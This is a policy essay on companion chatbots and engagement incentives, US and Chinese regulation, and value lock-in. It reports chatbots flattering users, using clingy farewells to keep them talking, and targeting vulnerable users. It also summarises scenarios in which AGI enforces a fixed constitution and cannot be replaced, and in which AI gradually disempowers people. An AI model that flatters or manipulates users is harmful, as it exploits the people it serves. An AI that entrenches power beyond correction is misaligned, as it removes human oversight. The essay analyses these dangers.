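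OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "our formal framework for model behavior", but OpenAI also describes it as "a target for where we want model behavior to go". Anthropic uses a similar document in training, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company's "intentions for Claude's values and behavior".

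A company can sincerely intend one thing and train its model to do another. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the flattering update of April 2025. To find out whether a company has kept a promise not to maximize engagement, outsiders would need evidence of several kinds:

- **What the company rewards.** It could disclose the measures it uses to train models and approve updates, and whether time spent or return visits are among them. This wouldn't be enough alone, because training on thumbs-up ratings can produce flattery without anyone measuring engagement.
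- **How the model treats unusual users.** Testers could simulate people who are lonely, gullible or already dependent. Typical conversations wouldn't expose a model that targets only a few users, as Williams and colleagues' did.
- **What users think later.** The company could give people different versions at random, then ask them some weeks afterwards, ideally after a break, whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

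American companies mostly decide for themselves whether to provide such evidence. Belli, who co-founded what became Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recounts how social media companies gave researchers access to data and later withdrew it. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying Facebook and Instagram, in 2024.

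Chatbots are even harder to study from outside. Researchers can create accounts and record what a feed shows them, as they did on TikTok, but only the user and the company can see a real conversation with a chatbot. Researchers therefore have to ask users to donate their chats, and those who agree may not be typical. Belli adds that SB 53, California's main law on AI safety testing, relies mostly on companies assessing themselves. A company can choose the test, define the harmful behaviour and publish the result without anyone else confirming it.

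Anyone can check whether ChatGPT suggests breaks as promised by chatting with it for hours. But outsiders can't easily find out whether the suggestions make people leave, or whether OpenAI would keep them if they did.

### How American law has responded

The best-known lawsuits over companion AI concern children. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using Character.AI for a long time, accused the company of negligence, unfair practices and offering a defective product. Other families brought similar cases. *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Character.AI and Google settled several of them in January 2026.

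The settlements probably gave other companies a reason to be careful, but they didn't establish a rule, because no court decided whether the product was defective. The terms are also secret, so rivals can't tell which features proved expensive. According to a guide by Chinese lawyers on Mondaq, Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop offering open-ended chat to under-18s. Sofi points out that the underlying design stayed the same for adults.

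An adult could sue too, but she would need to show a harm that a court recognizes. A death or a large financial loss would be easier to prove than a year of evenings she regrets. A lawsuit is a particularly poor remedy for someone whose values have changed, because she may no longer think she has lost anything.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information on how they test their chatbots' safety as companions and limit the effects on children and teenagers. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or any enforcement action, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

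States have moved faster:

| Law | Protection for all users | Additional protection for minors |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 | The company must say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published protocol against suicide and self-harm content | Reminders to take a break every three hours, and safeguards against sexually explicit material |
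| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | The company must look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer | The same |
| Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, from January 2027 | Safeguards mainly against suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation | Limits on manipulative tactics such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment |

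Adults therefore have some protection against the most acute dangers and a right to know they are talking to a machine. Just Security found no American statute that generally forbids companies from making adults dependent on a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues tested clingy farewells on adult volunteers. A companion chatbot that begs a 15-year-old not to leave could violate the Oregon and Washington laws, but these limits don't apply if the user is 25.

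The right to know that a chatbot is AI does little for the many adults who already know, and knowing didn't protect participants in Cheng and colleagues' study from flattery.

#### The case against broader rules

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are repeating mistakes they made with social media. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and warns that companies could face conflicting rules that still fail to protect children.

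Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, time limits set by law and a ban on chatbots for minors. Ambrose would instead give parents better controls. For example, a parent could mark an account as a child's once, when setting up a phone, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark and block the child. Other users wouldn't have to prove their age. Ambrose also supports measures against specific harms, including rules for conversations in which children talk about suicide, and would require companies to disclose paid content.

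There is a good argument that a law requiring age checks to protect users' autonomy could leave them with one less place to think aloud. The Chinese companion app MoMood, according to Mondaq, asks adults for their name and national identity number before they can talk to a virtual partner. Someone who has just identified herself to a company may reasonably hesitate to tell its chatbot that she is gay or that she dislikes her government.

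But parental controls don't protect adults. Ambrose also warns policymakers against scapegoating sycophancy. Blaming every harm on it would be a mistake, but Cheng and colleagues' results are a reason to require tests for it, even if a legal ban would be too hard to define.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits what American legislators can do. Sofi thinks a court could strike down a rule on how a chatbot must respond to particular things a user says, such as a requirement to stop being empathetic when the user seems distressed. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law on children's online safety probably violated the First Amendment, because they required platforms to assess and restrict content.

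Rules about a product's design are easier to defend, though it is unclear exactly which rules count as design. A timer that suggests a break after two hours works the same way whether the conversation is about a divorce or football. Sofi also proposes treating companies that run long-term chatbots somewhat like financial advisers, who have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. A company with such a duty could not use a lonely customer's disclosures to keep her online longer than is good for her. A court would still have to decide what her interests are, and therefore which of her selves the company should serve.

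#### Limits from abroad

Other governments already restrict American products. Italy's data protection authority fined the operator of Replika €5 million in April 2025 for how it handled personal data and checked users' ages. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to access platform data, which American law doesn't. Britain announced in June 2026 that it would bar under-16s from social media and under-18s from romantic companion chatbots. It also plans to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other chatbots, although McStay notes that the phrase is still undefined.

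These measures show that American companies can operate under tighter rules. They don't guarantee Americans the same protection, because a company can change its product in Rome or London without changing it in Chicago.

### Chinese companies also sell attention

China has its own commercial feeds and companion apps. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao and a companion app called Maoxiang. Mondaq describes how companion products can use people's attachment to a character to keep them using the product longer and spending more. Just Security cites industry estimates that the Chinese market for AI companions was worth 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in 2025. IBTimes UK reports that people had created more than eight million characters on Doubao alone.

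The Chinese government has both encouraged and restrained this business. In 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster development of companion applications, as Dong and Wang (2026) note in a Chinese law article on the new rules. Officials see uses for them in caring for children and keeping older people company.

China regulated feeds before it regulated companions. Since March 2022, companies that recommend content have had to let users turn off personalized recommendations and explain the basic logic behind them. They must also provide a mode for minors that limits content and time, according to an overview by the law firm Han Kun (2026). Americans have such a switch only if the company offers one or their state requires it. But if Chinese users resemble the participants on X, most will keep the default setting.

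### China's rules for humanlike AI

On 10 April 2026, the CAC, China's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services*, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services for the mainland public that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they provide that kind of interaction.

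The boundary is hard to draw for a general assistant. In Britain, many teenagers already confide in ChatGPT, although it was not sold to them as a companion. Geopolitechs asked in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* whether an ordinary text chatbot already counts as emotional interaction under the draft. The lawyers writing on Mondaq think that a nominal work assistant could be covered if it remembers an employee's moods and maintains a relationship with her.

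#### What companies must do

The measures forbid companies from catering excessively to users in ways that make them emotionally dependent or addicted and damage their real relationships. Companies also can't manipulate users psychologically into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or design a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing dependence. These bans protect adults as well as children.

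Other requirements are more specific:

- **Breaks.** After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to watch the time. If she seems overly dependent, it must also display a prominent notice that an AI is writing the replies.
- **Leaving.** The service must stop promptly when she asks to leave, and can't keep the conversation going to prevent her.
- **Crises.** If she appears to be at risk of suicide or serious financial loss, the company must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact.
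- **Minors.** Companies can't offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other humanlike services. There must be a minors' mode, and parents must be able to block characters and limit spending.
- **Data.** Users must be able to copy and delete their chats. Companies need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from them, unless another law allows it.

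The rule on leaving would forbid most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested. These include hinting at something the user will miss out on, the tactic that competition seems least likely to discourage.

Companies must assess their service's safety before launch, when they add features or make major changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They report to the provincial office of the CAC, which reviews the reports every year. App stores must check that an app has completed the process before they list it.

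The assessment covers time spent and users' ages, but Just Security notes that emotional dependence isn't a separate category. A company could therefore complete the assessment without directly measuring the harm the rules are meant to prevent. The maximum fine is also small, at 200,000 yuan, or roughly $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An order to suspend the service would hurt a company the size of ByteDance much more.

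#### What changed after the draft

The CAC had published a draft for public comment in December 2025. The final version is stricter in some respects and looser in others:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Users who say they will harm themselves | A human takes over the conversation | The company must intervene, but a human need not take over |
| Emotional companionship for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives, even with consent |
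| Older people | No service may imitate their relatives | Companies must give guidance and warn of risks |
| After two hours | A reminder to pause | A reminder to watch the time |
| Serious safety risks | If a user poses one, the company restricts her access and reports to the authorities | If the service poses one, the company restricts the service and keeps records |
| Work and study tools | No explicit exemption | Exempt without continuing emotional interaction |
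| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Several of these changes make the rules easier for companies to follow. Under the draft, a service with millions of users would have needed many trained staff to take over conversations about suicide. The final version also allows an elderly widow to talk to an imitation of her late husband, which the draft would have prohibited. The change for minors makes the rules stricter and overrides parents who would have agreed to a virtual companion.

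#### How companies responded

Tencent withdrew the user-made characters from its chatbot, Yuanbao, on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen did the same around 15 July. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security. NetEase, a games company, announced it would close its companion app Miaoshi. Workplace agents were unaffected, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026).

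The rules didn't require all of this, since they don't forbid adults from having AI boyfriends. But according to *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026), regulators hadn't released detailed standards, so developers didn't know how to comply. Removing the characters was safer than guessing how affectionate regulators would allow them to be.

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes Chen Liang, a law dean who expects the rules to move companies away from maximizing engagement and towards healthier products. Xinhua is a state news agency, and it is too early to tell whether he is right. But the withdrawals show that Beijing can make large companies give up a popular product within months.

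They are weaker evidence that people have become less dependent. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, where they could create new characters, and smaller companion apps kept running. Maoxiang's minors' mode offers only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. But its privacy policy says only that the app may check ages, and a teenager can register with an adult's identity or phone number. Someone who moves from a general chatbot to a dedicated companion app could even become more involved.

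Many users objected. Lv reports that some told companies to verify users' ages or charge for access instead of removing the characters for everyone. One user who had spent more than two years with a companion said her heart felt "hollow", according to The Straits Times' *‘Like my lover’*. Li Linlin compared the loss to parents forcing a couple apart.

Their grief doesn't prove that the companions were good for them. But neither the government nor the companies had to find out which users would have endorsed these relationships on reflection. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old who had used AI for support after moving to a city where she knew nobody her own age, told Fu she suspected another motive, that the government wanted women to have more children and saw AI partners as competition. Many other Chinese people share this suspicion, although Fu reports no direct evidence for it. They can't easily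 dismiss it, because officials don't have to defend the rule in an election or before an independent court.

### The same rules protect users and restrict speech

The article that bans making users dependent also bans political content. It begins with material that harms the nation's honour, incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the Party's name for accounts of history that challenge its own) or violates the core socialist values. It mentions flattery and addiction only further down. A company has to satisfy the same regulators on both subjects, and an app store can remove a service that hasn't completed its assessment.

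The final version also has a longer list of forbidden political content than the draft. Most of the additions were already illegal under the 2023 rules for generative AI, so this may not have changed much in practice. But the list means a companion app needs political filters even if its users only want to talk about their day.

Vague wording makes both kinds of rule more restrictive. Companies cannot be sure how much agreement is "excessive" or which remarks harm the nation's honour, so cautious ones remove more than the rules require. Much the same caution explains why users lost their companions in July and why Chinese chatbots avoid political subjects.

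Protecting people from dependence also requires monitoring them, because a company has to examine a user's most private conversations to notice that she is distressed or overly attached. It must also ask for an emergency contact when she registers. The same system could be used to look for political discontent. The measures require companies to protect privacy and not to share conversations without consent, unless other laws require it. The 2023 rules already require companies to report some illegal activities, so removing the draft's instruction to report risky users is only somewhat reassuring.

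American officials have much less power of this kind. They generally can't require a company to get approval before releasing a chatbot, and companies can challenge them in court. These limits partly explain why American adults have so little protection against products designed to make them dependent. They also make it harder for a president to remove opinions he dislikes.

Some protections, however, don't require the power to censor. American legislators could require chatbots to end a conversation when the user says goodbye, suggest a break after two hours, and let users move their chats to a rival service. An inspector could check all of these without judging anyone's opinions. A ban on excessive agreement would be much more dangerous, because someone would have to read a chatbot's answers and decide whether it had agreed too much. An official could easily decide that it had if it agreed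 with a user's complaints about the government.

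## Could values shaped by markets or by a state become permanent?

People can reverse most of the influences described so far. Voters can repeal a law, a company can withdraw a flattering model within days, and a student can delete an app. The objection to an American-led transition becomes far more serious if commerce can change values irreversibly. The argument for racing also depends on permanence, because its supporters fear that the CCP would use AI to lock in its ideology.

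### What counts as lock-in?

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, William MacAskill adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if two things are true:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance.

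Before values are locked in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different ones. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

Lock-in therefore reduces uncertainty about the future, but it doesn't require society to stop changing. Suppose ten moral outlooks could each come to dominate a country. Then an event leaves only two with a chance, and the country swings between them every 30 years. People there would see repeated upheaval, yet the country's values would be locked in. By contrast, a village that has kept the same customs for 300 years isn't locked in if a persuasive visitor could change them tomorrow.

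Values can be locked in even if nothing prevents them from changing. A ruling group may be able to adopt new values but never do so. Lock-in can also be good, since values can include a procedure for revising them. For example, a society could lock in a commitment to open debate.

People often confuse three claims: that an influence on values lasts, that it narrows the range of values in a society, and that the narrowing is irreversible. A feed might give the student a taste for short videos that she keeps for life, though her neighbours might have quite different tastes. If feeds gave everyone in the country similar tastes and ambitions, the range of values would have narrowed, but a new religion or a disastrous war could widen it again. The narrowing is irreversible only if hardly anything could widen the range again.

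### How a state could do it

MacAskill summarizes how a government could make its values last. He imagines one that dominates the world, has AGI and wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI could run the country, or the government could build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
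3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
4. As other AI systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still follow the constitution.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Each step removes something that has ended or changed past regimes. Rulers die, their successors hold different views, officials reinterpret the rules, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. An AGI that the government can reload doesn't age or change as new rulers take over.

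The point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent. If a government can secure its power for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to prepare for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A single country could also do the same within its borders, without dominating the world. The result would last if the country kept a stable share of world power, perhaps because defence had become much easier than attack. Two countries could also bind themselves with a treaty that AGI enforces, if each could verify how the other's military and police AI worked.

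China's controls are far weaker than this. Chinese companies test their chatbots against a list of 31 risks, but a Chinese model occasionally gives accurate answers about the Uyghurs, and foreigners can retrain it. The CCP has also changed its doctrine a lot since Mao, so its leaders may not want to bind themselves to today's version. The first step also requires developers to specify an AI's values and verify that it has them, which nobody can yet do reliably. If the original AGI had slightly the wrong values, checking its successors against it would preserve the mistake.

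MacAskill says the dominant power could be any country, a coalition or even a company, so the mechanism isn't specific to communism. He also doesn't treat lock-in as certain. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, which means that events this century will settle roughly a third of what is still open about how well the future goes. This is a personal judgement, and he offers no calculation to support it.

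### What could replace the enforcer in a market?

A market has nobody to write the constitution or check the successors. It could make a narrow set of values permanent only if many people's separate choices together preserved those values and no company could profit by offering an alternative. MacAskill describes two technologies that could have this effect without a dictator.

The first is the ability to design new beings. MacAskill expects most beings created after AGI to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers will choose, and he thinks parents could eventually choose many of their children's preferences too. Children now often reject their parents' beliefs. He cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, designing the next generation to share prevailing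 norms could end it.

Small differences in how faithfully parents pass on their views add up over generations. If one child in ten rejected her parents' moral outlook, only about 35 per cent of families would have handed it down without a break after ten generations. If parents could reduce this to one child in a thousand, 99 per cent would have.

A company could sell this as a service, and many parents would buy it without being forced, because they sincerely believe their values are right. But parents disagree, so faithful copying might preserve the present range of views instead of narrowing it to one. That would still be a kind of lock-in, because new outlooks would have little chance of appearing.

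The second technology is strong self-modification. People can already change what they want by making new friends, meditating or taking drugs, but only clumsily. MacAskill thinks they may eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt, and a political extremist could make her loyalty permanent. More moderate people might do something similar under social pressure, to prove that they would never adopt a view their community detests.

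Some preferences would last because the people who held them would want to keep them. Someone who chooses to obey a religious teacher, and also to keep wanting to obey him, has no reason to reverse the choice later. The student who watches videos past her bedtime could buy a treatment that stopped her minding. Without it, she might come to regret her habit again after a few weeks away from the app, but the treatment would make her endorse it permanently, however much she learned about how the feed had influenced her.

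Neither technology exists in this form, and MacAskill assumes that AGI will speed up their invention. He also says that self-modification matters for the long run mainly if the people who modify themselves keep power for a very long time. Most customers have little power individually, so their self-modification would matter for the long run mainly if they kept power collectively.

### An economy and culture that don't need people

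*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states may not keep serving people. They do so now partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

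This could happen without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions could lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI systems decide. People might even grow richer in absolute terms while their share of the economy shrank, so rising living standards could make the change hard to notice.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture, which they treat as a set of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, all of these have needed human hosts, which has limited how harmful a culture can become. A cult that told its members to starve, for example, would not last long. If AI systems made, selected and passed on most culture, an idea could spread because machines reproduced it easily, even if it was bad for people.

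Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, even Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, would readily behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the case shows how AI can help preserve a piece of culture.

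In a milder version of their scenario, human culture flourishes but loses its influence. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, who have new ways to make and share their art but are marginal within the states around them. Applied to values, the comparison suggests that people might go on disagreeing while other systems decided the future, and that the values of powerful actors could narrow even if everyone else's stayed diverse.

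This could make the effects of commerce permanent, but it also weakens companies' reason to influence people. Companies compete for people's attention because people, or advertisers who want to reach them, have money to spend. If AI systems earned and spent most of the money, hooking a human customer would be worth much less, and companies might neglect people's values instead of shaping them. Commercial influence might be strongest before that point, when many people had lost their jobs but still received an income and had a lot of free time.

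Governments could try to prevent this, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, people depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes. The researchers compare this to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments can more easily ignore their citizens. If the state protects people from harmful AI culture, it gains power over what they read and say, as China's rules on companion AI already show.

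### Feedback between models and their users

A narrower process may already have begun. AI companies train models on what people write and which answers they prefer. The models influence their users, and the companies train later models on what those users write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief.

In their mathematical model, a group of people and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown number, such as the height of a mountain. Each person takes imprecise measurements. She also tells the chatbot her current estimate and how confident she is, and the chatbot combines everyone's estimates and reports the result to her. She treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she said, so she counts her own opinion twice. The chatbot then learns from her inflated confidence, and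 the cycle repeats.

Two numbers describe how much they trust each other. The chatbot gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means full trust. If N counts everyone including the chatbot, each round trip multiplies the echoed confidence by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh the echo, and everyone's estimate settles on the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors become fixed and the whole group grows certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, the result is 1 when both weights are 0.1 and 4 when both are 0.2.

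Even a chatbot with millions of users might not pass this threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people discount large groups, so a poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. The people in the model also never talk to each other or discover that the chatbot is repeating them. Fact-checking, and AI models that learn from sources other than people, could weaken the loop. Values, unlike the height of a mountain, may also not have a right answer that measurements can reveal.

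#### Simulated and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority on four contentious questions from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played the authority, which learned its views only from those 100 simulated people. On every question, opinions bunched near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, gave them no new evidence and used one model for all of them.

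The real data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues picked out the concepts that people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They counted a set of messages as more diverse if its concepts lay further apart on the tree. Their main tests used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The results were mixed:

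- Over the year, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.
- On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each time the website switched to a newer version of the same model, which happened three times. Some of these results weakened under other measures, and one pointed the other way.
- Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures linked new versions to lower diversity, but only two of the links were statistically significant.

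The measure tracks what people write about, which can differ from what they believe. Two people who disagree about abortion may mention the same concepts, and someone who starts using ChatGPT mainly for theology homework may mention fewer without changing her views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other changes around the time of an update could also explain the results. They describe a loss of diversity as an early indicator of lock-in and a weaker condition than lock-in, and a year of messages can't show whether such a loss is permanent.

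Personalized chatbots might entrench people's views without making them more alike. One chatbot could reinforce a woman's beliefs while another reinforced her neighbour's opposite ones. Both people might become harder to persuade, but the country would keep its range of views. The feedback loop doesn't depend on profit, since a public chatbot that learned from its users would create one too.

### How strong is the commercial case?

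For commerce alone to lock in values, five claims would all have to be true. The evidence becomes thinner from one to the next:

| Claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Products change what people value | Experiments have found small changes in political opinions and in reliance on chatbots | Studies of deeper values over several years |
| The changes last | Some habits outlast an experiment, but most persuasion from a single conversation fades | The effect of years of daily use |
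| People's values become more alike | Qiu and colleagues found mixed changes in the topics people discuss | Repeated measurements of what people believe |
| The narrowing reaches whoever controls the future | Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary people could lose their influence | Evidence on whose values would then prevail |
| Nobody can reverse it | MacAskill describes technologies that could prevent a reversal | The technologies themselves |

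Someone who gave each claim a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole chain about 8 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why proving that feeds form lasting habits doesn't establish lock-in. Nor can a sceptic dismiss the possibility by finding one doubtful step, because even an 8 per cent chance of permanently losing good values would be worth a great deal of effort to avoid.

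The five claims describe only one way commercial influence could become permanent. A government could also entrench influence that wouldn't have lasted by itself. Suppose a fashion on social media persuades most voters that some group of people, or some kind of AI system, doesn't deserve legal protection. That view might normally fade within a decade. But if the country adopted an AI-enforced constitution reflecting that view during the decade, the view could outlast everyone who had held it.

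MacAskill gives a more hopeful example of the same process. America's founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognizable form for over 250 years. If America builds AI-enforced institutions on them, the founders will have influenced the very long run. In such cases, a small influence on values could matter enormously because of when it happens.

### Would markets undo their own influence?

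Markets also reward novelty. If most companies sold people the same culture, a rival could attract customers by offering something else. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that people who worry about lock-in underestimate such forces. Marx identified real dangers in industrial capitalism, including low wages and concentrated power, but he didn't foresee how markets and democratic governments would respond. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Competitors can invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a company, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

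This argument is stronger about wealth than about values. Goldstein and Salib say that markets reveal knowledge people can't put into words, by letting them choose among many products at different prices. But if products have influenced what people want, their choices partly reflect that influence. New companies also don't necessarily bring new incentives. Facebook displaced MySpace, and TikTok then took much of young people's attention from Facebook, but all three sold advertising. Endless new songs, shows and apps could still fall within a narrow range if they all had to hold people's attention to survive.

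In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues', in which each loss of human influence leads to another, leave out feedback in the opposite direction. People interpret what is happening to them, organize, resist and sometimes reverse it. Some become attached to a technology, while others turn against it because they feel pressured to use it. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering model is a small example of such a correction.

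Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and the law, and that countries that held back could fall behind. This shows only that resistance could fail. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, though conflict could also end with a winner who imposed lock-in on everyone else.

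#### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical about lock-in itself. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he says that MacAskill conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world. In the other, competition continues until the values that compete best become the most common.

Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change, as do those of individuals during their lives. Even software decays, although people can copy it perfectly. A successful takeover would probably require one AI to outgrow everyone else very suddenly, which he considers unlikely. He accepts that competition might make values converge in the long run, but he thinks they would converge much faster if people created a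 central power to regulate competition, even one meant to protect moral reflection.

MacAskill's 2025 essay contains a partial reply to Hanson's doubt that AI values would stay stable. A nation's values change because its members die, disagree and face new circumstances, and nobody can ask its founders what they meant. A government with AGI could reload the original AI system and ask it. This would work even if every other AI system drifted, as long as the original understood new situations well enough to judge them and could still enforce its judgement. Nobody has tested this, so Hanson's doubt remains reasonable.

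MacAskill also argues that values need not keep changing just because they always have. His analogy is a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but ends up in one slot. Death, conquest and new inventions have driven much past change, and advanced technology could reduce all three. The analogy shows that change can stop, but not whether human history resembles a roulette wheel.

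Hanson's objection weakens the commercial case more than the case about states, because a market has no original set of values to reload. As long as some people want to change back, a company can make money by helping them. Commercial lock-in would require that demand to disappear, either because people had altered themselves to no longer want change, or because those who still wanted it had no money. His warning about regulators also applies to attempts to prevent commercial lock-in, since an authority strong enough to stop markets from shaping values could impose its own.

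### How to tell drift from lock-in

Values can change for a long time without becoming locked in. To detect a loss of human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to labour and to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. They also suggest measuring how much popular culture people still create, how common and how deep relationships with AI become, and whether elections still change what governments do.

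These measures would show whether people were losing influence, but a falling number could still recover. To distinguish drift from lock-in, researchers would also have to look at what happens when someone tries to reverse a change:

| What to observe | Sign of drift | Sign of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| People who stop using a product for several months | Their values move back or become more varied | Their values stay the same, and so do those of almost everyone else who stops |
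| Young people | Many reject their elders' views | Almost none do, because their parents or a company chose their preferences |
| Companies offering a different kind of product | They find customers and survive | Nobody wants the alternative, or those who do can't pay for it |
| Attempts to change the law | Some succeed and alter how institutions behave | They fail, or succeed without changing anything |
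| AI systems that enforce rules | People can amend the rules and replace the systems | The systems answer only to a fixed original and can stop anyone from replacing them |

One sign alone could mislead. People might keep their values after leaving a product because they had thought them over and still agreed with them, and young people might agree with their elders because their elders were right. Several signs together would be more worrying, especially if people who wanted to change course no longer could.

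Researchers can start on the first row now. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users, much as other researchers have altered feeds. If such a trial ran for years and then restored the original chatbot, it could show whether people's views became more alike and whether that effect faded afterwards. The trial couldn't prove that a change was permanent, but if views quickly became varied again, that would be good evidence that it wasn't.

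## Would American or Chinese leadership leave people freer to reflect?

People work out what they value while competing for money, votes and territory, and the competition can change their conclusions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He thinks deliberation lets us become the people we want to be, whereas competition pushes us to become people who can win and to adopt whatever ideas spread best.

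Competition interferes with deliberation through both commercial influence and ideological control. A company may train its assistant to please customers because it is competing for revenue, and a party may censor chatbots to keep power. Both can do this without knowing what the people they influence would value after careful thought.

### Separating competition from deliberation

One remedy would be to pause competition until people had finished thinking. Christiano imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who agree to stop fighting while they work out their disagreements. They would also have to halt economic development, since any development could give one of them an advantage later. He considers such a pause too uncertain and distant to rely on for now.

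He proposes separating competition from reflection instead. Alice and Bob would go on competing, but in a way that didn't affect the conclusions they reached. People can already try to compete first and think later, though years of competing will have changed them by then. Advanced AI could make the separation easier. Alice's AI system would earn money and keep her safe while she thought. Once she knew what she wanted, she would tell it how to use the influence it had gained.

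This works only if the AI does what Alice wants. If the most competitive systems have goals of their own, she must rely on one of them or fall behind, and society may end up pursuing those goals. Christiano wants to separate the question of what we should do from which AI design makes the most money.

Commercial assistants already combine protecting users' attention with competing for it. An assistant could help a student who watches videos past her bedtime by filtering her feed and blocking its advertisements. But if the assistant's maker earns more when she is attached to it, the maker is also competing for her attention.

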